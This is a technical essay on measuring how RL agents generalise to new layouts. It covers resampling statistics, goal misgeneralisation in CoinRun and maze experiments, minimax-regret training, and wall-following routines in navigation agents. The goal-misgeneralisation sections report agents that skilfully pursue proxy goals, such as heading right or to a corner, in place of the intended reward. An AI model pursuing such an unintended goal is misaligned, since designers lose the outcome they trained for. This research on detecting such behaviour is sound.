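On a single layout, a profile shows whether runs score similarly or split between success and failure. If five runs each score 40%, F is 100% until τ reaches 40%, then zero. If two runs are perfect and three fail, F is 40% for every τ below 100%. But a profile pooled over all runs and layouts would be the same for all three patterns in the table of runs by layouts, because each has eight successes and eight failures. The interquartile mean would also be the same, at 50%.

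Their third tool, the stratified bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing runs, separately for each game. This suits the Atari benchmark, where researchers train a separate agent for each game. In layout experiments, the same agent usually attempts every layout, so resampling each layout separately wrongly treats its scores as independent. In the "half the runs" pattern, this would give a standard error of 12.5 points, compared with 25 from resampling whole runs. Evaluators should therefore resample whole runs when one agent plays all the layouts. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

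These tools can change conclusions about generalisation. When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed ProcGen results with ten runs per game, one method reported to improve on prioritised level replay had only a 40–50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game. Five years later, Vinitsky argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (2026) that the field still has no consistent statistical procedures and that even 50 seeds can be too few.

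### Testing an explanation of 74% against 55%

A success rate also has an error of its own, even for a single frozen agent. If the agent succeeds with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 55% from 100 episodes, this is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%.

Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025), in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained a PPO agent to steer an underwater robot between obstacles to an exit. Its success rate averaged about 74% during training but was 55% in 100 test episodes, each with ten randomly placed obstacles. They attributed the gap to a difference in difficulty, the change from an evolving policy to a fixed one, and the small number of test episodes.

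The small sample can't account for most of the gap. If the agent's true success rate were 74%, the chance of 55 or fewer successes in 100 episodes would be about one in 30,000. Mari and colleagues suggest that a policy with a true rate of around 70% might reasonably score this low, but even then the chance is only about one in 900. If the test layouts come from the same generator as the training ones, with a new layout for each episode, these probabilities already include the chance of drawing unusually hard layouts.

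Mari and colleagues also point out that the training average includes early, exploratory stages. But those stages lower the average, so excluding them would probably widen the gap.

The other explanations are more plausible. The training environment contained up to ten obstacles, according to one description, so some training layouts may have been easier. The fixed policy was also deterministic, and in Miner, switching from sampled to greedy actions made good agents do worse than random play. Running the same checkpoint with sampled actions on newly generated training layouts, and then on the test layouts, would help separate these two explanations.

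None of this affects the study's main comparison. A standard obstacle-avoidance planner succeeded in only 8% of episodes on the same 100 layouts, and a gap of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance.

### A different draw of layouts

The choice of test layouts can determine whether a small difference looks significant. Keshari compared two network designs on held-out Heist layouts, combining three separate draws of layouts with 128 episodes per agent in each.

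Analysed separately, the three draws gave p-values between 0.028 and 0.27 for the difference between the designs. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good.) With the same trained agents, a researcher using the conventional threshold of 0.05 could therefore have found a significant difference or not, depending on the draw. The agents also sampled their actions, so chance within episodes probably contributed to the variation.

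This is easy to overlook in ProcGen, because each evaluation draws a different selection of layouts unless the user sets a seed. Keshari fixed the seeds and averaged the three draws for each run. The draws should not be counted as three independent runs, because the same trained agents played in all of them.

### More episodes, more layouts or more runs

Suppose R trained agents each attempt the same L layouts, with E episodes per layout. The variance of their average success rate is approximately

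V_run ÷ R + V_layout ÷ L + V_mix ÷ (R × L) + V_episode ÷ (R × L × E)

V_run measures how much agents differ in overall ability, and V_layout measures how much layouts differ in difficulty. V_mix measures how much particular agents suit particular layouts. V_episode measures the random variation that remains when the same agent repeats the same layout. The standard error is the square root of the total.

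For example, take five runs, 20 layouts and five episodes per layout, with V_run = 0.04, V_layout = 0.09, V_mix = 0.04 and V_episode = 0.09. Each change in the table multiplies the number of test episodes by ten:

| Evaluation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 runs, 20 layouts, 5 episodes per layout | 11.4 points |
| 50 episodes per layout | 11.4 points |
| 200 layouts | 9.2 points |
| 50 runs | 7.3 points |

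More episodes on the same layouts make almost no difference here, because luck within episodes was already a tiny part of the error. They would matter more with a single agent on a handful of layouts. More layouts help if the claim is about everything the generator can produce. Finding out whether another training seed would do as well requires more training runs, which take a lot of compute because each one trains another agent.

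If the claim concerns only a fixed set of layouts, such as the 20 Sokoban levels, the V_layout term drops out. It also largely cancels when the evaluator tests two methods on the same layouts and compares their scores layout by layout, because a hard layout lowers both scores.

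## When the agent competently seeks the wrong goal

An agent that fails on a new layout has often got lost, hit an obstacle or run out of time, but it can also cross the maze efficiently and arrive at the wrong place. Researchers call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Training on more layouts of the same kind may not fix it, and a success rate can fail to reveal it at all.

### Wrong goal, poor skill or bad reward

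*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs when the environment changes after training. The agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, the failure is one of skill.

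Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between lacking skill and seeking the wrong goal with an agent in a 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second character that knew the order often accompanied it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced its companion with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring far worse than a random policy. An agent without useful skills tends to score about as well as a random policy, so a score well below that is a hint that the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

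In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it in the new layouts. This differs from a badly specified reward, such as a shaping reward that the agent exploits, where the agent scores highly on the reward it was given but behaves in a way the designer dislikes.

According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can fail in this way only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work elsewhere, and there must be a proxy goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in the new layouts. Even then, whether the failure occurs depends on which goal the network and training algorithm lead the agent to learn.

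### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

A shortage of training levels is an unlikely cause, since Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network did well on new CoinRun levels after training on far fewer. The platforms and monsters varied a great deal in training, but the position of the coin did not. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect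 them anywhere.

A success rate can make the original agent look half-competent. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the path of an agent heading right. With so many levels, chance can't explain the 3.6-point difference. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also watched it jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with their proprietary method collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, after a person had told it which of two candidate rewards was the right one.

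The usual random-agent baseline would probably be too low here, because an agent acting randomly seldom gets far enough to reach a coin by chance. A better baseline is the same trained agent with the coin made invisible, which leaves its other skills unchanged. Shah and colleagues tested this and found almost identical rewards with and without a visible coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than expected from their invisible-coin baseline, so the agents may not have ignored it entirely.

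The episode at the wall is a success if the criterion is "reached the end of the level" and a failure if it is "collected the coin". An agent that collects the coin halfway through the level gets the opposite results, because collecting the coin ends the episode. In the training levels the two criteria give the same result on every episode, so an evaluator could easily choose the wrong one without noticing.

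Even the right criterion leaves open why an agent failed. These two invented agents each attempt 100 levels with moved coins:

| Outcome | Agent that heads right | Clumsy agent that seeks coins |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the coin | 55 | 55 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 40 | 5 |
| Died or got stuck | 5 | 40 |

Both agents have a success rate of 55%, but the clumsy agent needs practice with obstacles, while the agent that heads right needs training levels where heading right earns no reward.

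### Cheese, keys and shields

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted ProcGen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner and tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a square region around the corner. The agent did better with cheese anywhere in the maze as the region grew, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

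Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In a second maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. If the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, it generalised well, and its training was consistent with either goal.

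In the Keys and Chests environment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display and left the remaining chests unopened. If success means opening all the chests, an agent that does so after a long detour still succeeds, and only its discounted return would reflect the wasted time.

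Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows that a longer episode can be enough to expose a wrong goal. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of +1 for each apple it collects. When a monster catches it, it gets −1, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

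Shah and colleagues trained separate groups of agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the 200-step test, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

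The agents with short training still gave apples some weight. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". They trained each group with ten seeds but dropped the best and worst before averaging, so the results don't show how often a run goes badly wrong. An evaluator who tested the agents on thousands of new grids for 25 steps each would probably have seen no problem.

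### Why a 98% score can hide the wrong goal

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 mazes, with the cheese in the corner in 980 of them and elsewhere in the other 20. The only reward is 1 for finding the cheese, with no discount. A policy that always goes to the corner, and never meets the cheese on the way in the other 20 mazes, gets a total reward of 980 out of a possible 1,000, or 98%.

Early in training, this agent might reach the corner in only 80% of mazes, for an average return of 0.784. As it gets better at reaching the corner, its average return rises to 0.98, a gain of 0.196 without any progress towards seeking cheese. Learning to seek cheese as well could add at most another 0.02.

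Switching to success rate doesn't help, even with "found the cheese" as the criterion, because the success rate is also 98%. New mazes from the same generator don't help either. About 98% of them have cheese in the corner, so the agent scores about 98% on those too, and its generalisation gap is close to zero. The fault becomes visible only when the evaluator scores the two kinds of maze separately:

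0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%

A small test set may not contain any mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The chance that 20 mazes from this generator all have cheese in the corner is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. With 100 mazes it is still 13%. An evaluator who suspects a particular proxy goal should build test mazes where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different places.

### When a wrong-goal policy is good enough

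In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this kind of example. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

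Let α be the share of distinguishing layouts in training, and let β be the share where the agent is later used. All other layouts are non-distinguishing. Real training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if

α ≤ ε

then at least one policy meets the training standard, is optimal for the proxy goal in use, and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal there.

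The proof constructs such a policy. It maximises the proxy on every layout, and on distinguishing layouts it does so in a way that is bad for the true goal. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing layouts and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the layouts, and therefore more than βC on average.

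In the corner example, α is 0.02. If training can stop at any policy whose return is within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at the policy that always goes to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in every maze the agent meets after training, that policy may find none of it.

The theorem shows only that a wrong-goal policy can pass, and training may well produce a better policy. But an α above ε doesn't guarantee safety. If the wrong-goal policy loses only 0.5 on each distinguishing layout, its average loss is 0.5α, so it can pass with α as high as 2ε.

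When α is zero, even perfect training does not guarantee that the agent will pursue the right goal in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict badly somewhere else. If we know only that training produces a capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, that agent may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

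### Training against the largest regret

Average return is forgiving here because it weights each kind of layout by how common it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. Writing J(π, c) for the average return of policy π on layout c, as before, the regret is

regret(π, c) = best possible return on c − J(π, c)

The policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is somewhere else. Its average regret over the training mazes is only 0.02. In minimax-regret training, an imagined adversary chooses the mixture of layouts that maximises a policy's average regret, and training looks for the policy for which this maximum is lowest. Against the corner policy, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret would be 1.

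Their second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has an average return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of layouts in the environment, whatever the proxy goal. This holds because a policy that sees the whole layout can in principle act optimally on every one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst mixture the adversary can choose, and therefore on every other mixture.

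The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Training can reach the distinguishing layouts. If the cheese can never leave the corner in the simulator, the adversary has nothing to choose.
- The reward is correct on those layouts. Designers may not have checked it there, because the layouts are rare.
- The adversary finds the worst mixture. If it gets within some margin of the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to that margin.
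- The agent sees the whole layout. If it sees only nearby tiles, it can't always avoid dead ends, so its lowest achievable worst-case regret is above zero. It may then have no incentive to improve on layouts where its regret is already below that level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the layouts where the agent's return was lowest, but the adversary filled its collection with impossible mazes. In the corner environment, about 80% of the stored mazes had no route to the cheese at most settings of α. The agents then learned little about mazes of any kind. Selecting for high regret should exclude impossible mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better on them.

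### Tests with rare distinguishing layouts

To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments based on the earlier mazes. Each uses a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls:

| Environment | Most training layouts | Distinguishing layouts | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
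| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate random places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share α from one layout in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Every method used PPO with 200 million steps of training experience, or 400 million for Keys and Chests. They tested the finished agents on 256 distinguishing layouts. (Some of these were unsolvable, so even an ideal agent would fall short of a perfect score.)

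Domain randomisation drew layouts at the fixed share α, and its agents sought the wrong goal whenever α was below the level in the last column. They still did well on ordinary layouts, and they scored highly when Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured them by the proxy goal. Without the proxy score, low return could also have meant that the agents could not find their way.

The regret-based methods, ACCEL and a robust version of prioritised level replay, trained only on stored layouts with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary layout into a distinguishing one. Both methods needed the best possible return on each layout. One version calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm, and the other used the best return the agent had achieved on that layout as an estimate.

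In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of layouts were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments, even when only one layout in 100,000 was distinguishing. In most cases, the adversary trained the agent on distinguishing layouts far more often than the generator produced them.

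At very low shares of distinguishing layouts, the weaker methods rarely encountered one to store, and their agents reverted to the proxy goal. At α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create distinguishing layouts, for instance by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed cheese in 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents that did well overall failed at particular positions, though they ran this check on only one of the eight seeds for each setting.

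The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. In a maze with few chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so its best return so far is likely to be below the best possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never got more than 1 and now averages 1, its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is 2. The adversary then passes over the layouts that the agent most needs to train on.

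More training can partly substitute for a better choice of layouts. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing wrong-goal agents when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation still did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, though, because they also played layouts to estimate regret.

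The share of training levels that domain randomisation needs to alter depends on the task and on what the agent observes. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation marked the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had a single layer, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small shares.

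The graphs show only means and standard errors over runs, so a middling score near one of these thresholds may be an average of some runs that sought the cheese and others that always went to the corner.

### How far behaviour justifies talk of a goal

Shah and colleagues define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour performs well in a given setting. The network need not contain any representation of that goal. "The agent wants to reach the corner" is then a convenient way of saying that the agent keeps going there. Under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour.

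Langosco and colleagues tried to determine whether a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level is aiming to move right or to reach the wall there. They made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

But PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different proxies, so it is hard to name one goal for the whole system.

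Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal method for deciding whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of the agent. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeker, and 0.07 for the path of an agent that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. These paths came from hand-written rules instead of trained networks, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

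In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with cheese in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so "it seeks the corner" would be a poor summary of its behaviour.

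The agent's choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the time whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the walking distance.

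They also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network's processing tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had cheese in the same place. Changing a single value in one of these channels could often steer the agent towards a chosen part of the maze. The network therefore represented the cheese's position, even though the agent sometimes walked away from the cheese.

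An agent's choices can still be orderly enough that it is useful to describe them in terms of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most on one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices on held-out pairs. The predictions identified the object the agent chose more often about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

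The agents often kept object preferences from the first stage of training through the second, so two agents with the same final task and similar training returns could later make different choices. But each agent had only one training seed, so some differences between agents may be due to chance.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both groups trained image-processing networks with PPO in mazes, so even a similar earlier experiment may not reveal which proxy a new agent has learned.

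## Telling the intended skill from a narrower search routine

An agent that runs past the cheese to the corner is pursuing the wrong goal. Another agent may pursue the cheese but find it by a method that works only in certain mazes. For example, it might follow the left-hand wall until it reaches the cheese, when the designer wanted it to work out a good route from what it sees and remembers.

A fixed way of covering space like this is a search routine. An observer who watches the agent only in mazes where both succeed cannot tell the routine from the intended skill, so the distinction has to depend on what the agent would do in other layouts. If someone opened a shorter route through a wall, an agent with the intended skill would take it once it noticed the opening, while a wall follower might keep taking the longer route or no longer reach the goal.

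### The left-hand rule

In a maze made of cells, an agent following the left-hand rule turns left whenever it can. Otherwise it goes straight if possible, turns right if not, and turns back only at a dead end.

Take a maze with N cells and no loops, so that exactly one route connects any two cells. It has N − 1 passages, because every cell after the first needs one passage to join it to the rest, and any extra passage would create a loop. Each passage is the only link between the parts of the maze on either side of it. An agent that goes through must come back the same way, and the rule brings it back only after it has explored everything on the far side. The agent therefore walks each passage once in each direction. It returns to its start, having visited every cell, after

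2(N − 1) moves

For example, a maze of 10 × 10 cells has 99 passages, and a full circuit takes 198 moves. With a limit of 198 moves, the rule scores 100% without using any information about where the goal is. With a limit of 50 moves, the agent reaches between 25 and 50 of the 99 other cells, because it uses no passage more than twice. If the goal is placed at random among those 99 cells, the agent's success rate is between 25% and 51%.

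Wall-following isn't guaranteed to reach the goal in a maze with loops. Suppose the goal is beside a block of walls in the middle of the maze, and the block doesn't touch the outer wall. An agent following the outer wall eventually returns to an earlier cell facing the same way. Since the rule depends only on the agent's position and direction, the agent repeats the same circuit until the episode ends, however long the episode is. The agent also misses a goal in the middle of an open room, unless it leaves the wall when the goal comes into view.

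The success rate of the rule on a set of layouts is

w × F(T)

where w is the share of layouts in which the goal lies on the wall that the agent follows, and F(T) is the share of those in which it arrives within the time limit T. With plenty of time, the same agent would score 95% on a test set where w is 95% and 20% on one where w is 20%.

### From small mazes to very large ones

Success in mazes much larger than the training ones looks like good evidence of a general skill. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced the level-editing method ACCEL. Its agents trained for about 350 million steps on 15 × 15 grids, seeing only part of the maze at a time. The researchers then tested them without further training in loop-free 51 × 51 mazes. ACCEL's agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for prioritised level replay (PLR), the next best method.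 In 101 × 101 mazes, two versions of ACCEL succeeded in 8% and 7% of attempts, compared with 4% for PLR and for domain randomisation.

The researchers also observed that successful agents "approximately follow the left-hand rule". So the agents that did best in the large mazes seem to have learned a routine that suits this particular kind of maze.

The published comparison covers only trained agents, but we can estimate how a scripted left-hand rule would have done. In the usual construction, cells sit on alternate tiles, so a 51 × 51 maze has 625 cells and 1,249 open tiles. A full circuit takes 2 × 1,248 = 2,496 forward moves, plus at most about 1,700 steps for turning on the spot. The script would therefore finish its circuit in under 4,200 steps and solve every maze within the time limit, which was over 5,000 steps.

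ACCEL's 53%, out of a possible 100%, suggests that its agents had not fully mastered even the wall-following routine. The figure is an average over five runs, so some agents may have followed walls reliably while others didn't.

Size alone doesn't make a maze a test of memory, because an agent that follows the left-hand rule explores every corner of a loop-free maze while keeping track of little more than the wall beside it. The paper nevertheless describes the largest maze as one where an agent must keep track of its location to explore every corner.

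Results on other layouts give a mixed picture. The table compares success in a smaller loop-free maze with success in FourRooms, where gaps in the walls connect four open rooms in a ring:

| Training method | Loop-free maze | FourRooms |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 45% ± 10 | 77% ± 10 |
| PLR | 62% ± 9 | 64% ± 4 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 93% ± 7 | 72% ± 7 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% ± 12 | 90% ± 8 |

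The version of ACCEL that started from empty rooms had a large advantage in the loop-free maze and none in FourRooms, as we would expect if its agents followed walls. The version that started from random levels did well in both. Its agents may have had a broader skill, or they may have followed walls until they saw the goal across a room.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

An agent that follows walls may also have learned other things. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents in the Habitat simulator to reach a point given relative to their start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. Each agent could sense only its own position and heading, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that it had not moved normally.

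The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. Wijmans and colleagues then tested them on 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, with up to 2,000 steps per episode. They compared the results with those of a sighted agent from earlier work and a Bug algorithm, a script that heads straight for the target until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it can continue. The script normally has to guess whether to follow the wall left or right, but here an oracle gave it the better direction.

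| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% ± 1.3 | 62.9% ± 1.6 |
| Bug algorithm with oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Sighted, with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-following script has the highest success rate of the three, and sight appears to give no advantage on that measure. The script ranks last on SPL, which also accounts for path length. In successful episodes, average path efficiency was 66% for the blind agent, 46% for the script and 88% for the sighted agent. The comparison with the sighted agent is rough, because that agent trained on a different and larger set of buildings.

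The blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall, although their reward favoured speed. Wijmans and colleagues suggest the agents did this because they couldn't see obstacles and didn't know the building. To test the second part of this explanation, the researchers trained agents in only one house each, using three houses in total. These agents learned the shortest routes and did not follow walls. They succeeded 100% of the time in their training house and 0% of the time in new ones.

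The single-house agents also used a fixed coordinate system for the house, while the other agents used coordinates relative to their starting point, so the experiment changed two things at once. An agent that has learned which way to turn at each coordinate of one house could not use that knowledge in another, so the change of coordinates may account for part of the fall to 0%.

### What the blind agents remembered

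A simple wall follower needs to remember very little. To test how much the blind agents used their memory, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at every step from only the most recent observations. Success fell to nearly zero when the memory was rebuilt from a single observation. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

Cutting an agent's memory in this way puts it in a situation it never faced in training, which could exaggerate the effect. Agents trained with a limited memory did better than agents whose memory was cut after training. But even with a 256-step memory, the longest that Wijmans and colleagues could feasibly train, agents did not match those with unlimited memory. A long memory doesn't prove that an agent builds a map, since some Bug algorithms must also remember where they first hit a wall.

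The memory transplant is a more direct test. Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a start to a target, then copied its final memory into a second agent trained to use such memories to make the same journey. The second agent took more direct paths and rarely followed walls, and its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

The transplanted memory accounted for about 13 points of that 22-point gain, since second agents that trained and started with an empty memory scored about 72%. Those agents scored higher than the first agent partly because the second journey took place only if the first had succeeded. Leaving out the first agent's failures would raise its SPL to about 66%.

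A stored list of moves is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain. The second agents did equally well when they travelled back from the target to the start. They also skipped detours that the first agents had made. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 of the first journeys by hand and found detours in 62% of them. As a control, they also moved an untrained network along the same paths and gave its memory to second agents, which helped no more than an empty memory.

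They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network. An agent can therefore build something like a map while following walls. An evaluator who watched only its first journey would see the wall following and could easily miss the map.

The same evidence doesn't exist for agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to draw floor plans from a sighted agent's memory, an untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%) but lower on another measure of accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). They suspect that sight lets an agent manage without a detailed map.

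### What a divergence allows us to infer

Suppose that return rises during training while success on held-out layouts stays flat, and someone concludes that the agent has learned only a search routine. The conclusion depends on several premises, each of which needs its own measurement:

| Premise | Measurement | If the measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Return rose | Return from frozen checkpoints, for each run | There may be nothing to explain |
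| Held-out success did not rise | Success on the same held-out layouts at both checkpoints, with an interval | Chance may be hiding a real gain |
| Speed is not the cause | Steps taken on layouts solved at both checkpoints | The agent may have found shorter routes |
| Partial credit is not the cause | Return of failed episodes, with shaping reward logged separately | Failures may simply be earning more |
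| Memorisation is not the cause | Success on new layouts from the training generator | The agent may know its training layouts by heart |
| A wrong goal is not the cause | Success on layouts that separate the goal from likely proxies | The agent may be heading skilfully for something else |
| Failures cluster where a named routine fails | Success by kind of layout, alongside a script of the routine | The agent's method remains unknown |

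Showing that held-out success has not changed between checkpoints requires more data than people often collect. With 100 independent episodes at each checkpoint and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a result of "no significant change" is compatible with a true gain of ten points.

If speed and partial credit are ruled out, the rise in return and the flat success rate must have been measured on different layouts, given the earlier breakdown of average return.

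That usually suggests memorisation. But if the agent does just as well on new layouts from the training generator, memorisation is not the answer either. The held-out set must then contain layouts that are harder or different in kind, and a search routine becomes a plausible explanation. In this invented example, an agent trains only on loop-free mazes and changes from wandering about to following the outer wall:

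| Success rate | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes, all loop-free | 46% | 90% |
| New loop-free mazes | 46% | 90% |
| New mazes with the goal off the outer wall | 44% | 0% |
| Held-out set, half of each kind of new maze | 45% | 45% |

The row for new loop-free mazes shows that the agent's method generalises, and the row below it shows where the method stops working. The 45% stays flat because a large gain and an equally large loss happen to cancel. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows would probably diagnose memorisation and add more training mazes, which would only strengthen the routine if the new mazes were also loop-free.

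A wandering agent sometimes reaches a goal in the middle of a maze by chance, but a strict wall follower never does. The fall from 44% to 0% is therefore much better evidence of wall following than the flat average is. A general lack of skill might keep success low on these mazes, but it wouldn't normally make a previously successful agent fail on all of them.

Even this pattern supports only a claim about behaviour in the mazes tested. Several routines may fail in the same places, and the table may not list every alternative. For example, if the mazes with the goal off the wall were also larger, the agent might have failed because it ran out of time.

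### When searching is part of the skill

Calling a routine "narrow" assumes that a better method was available. In an unfamiliar loop-free maze, an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells cannot know which branch leads to the goal. However skilled it is, it must enter some wrong branches and back out. The left-hand rule does this without walking any passage more than twice, so a highly skilled explorer might move in much the same way.

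Adding a search routine can be the best way to improve generalisation. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 200 levels of ProcGen's maze game. An agent rewarded for visiting as many different places as possible scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training ones, while an agent rewarded for finding the cheese scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a specific route to a reward is easier to memorise than a general habit of exploring.

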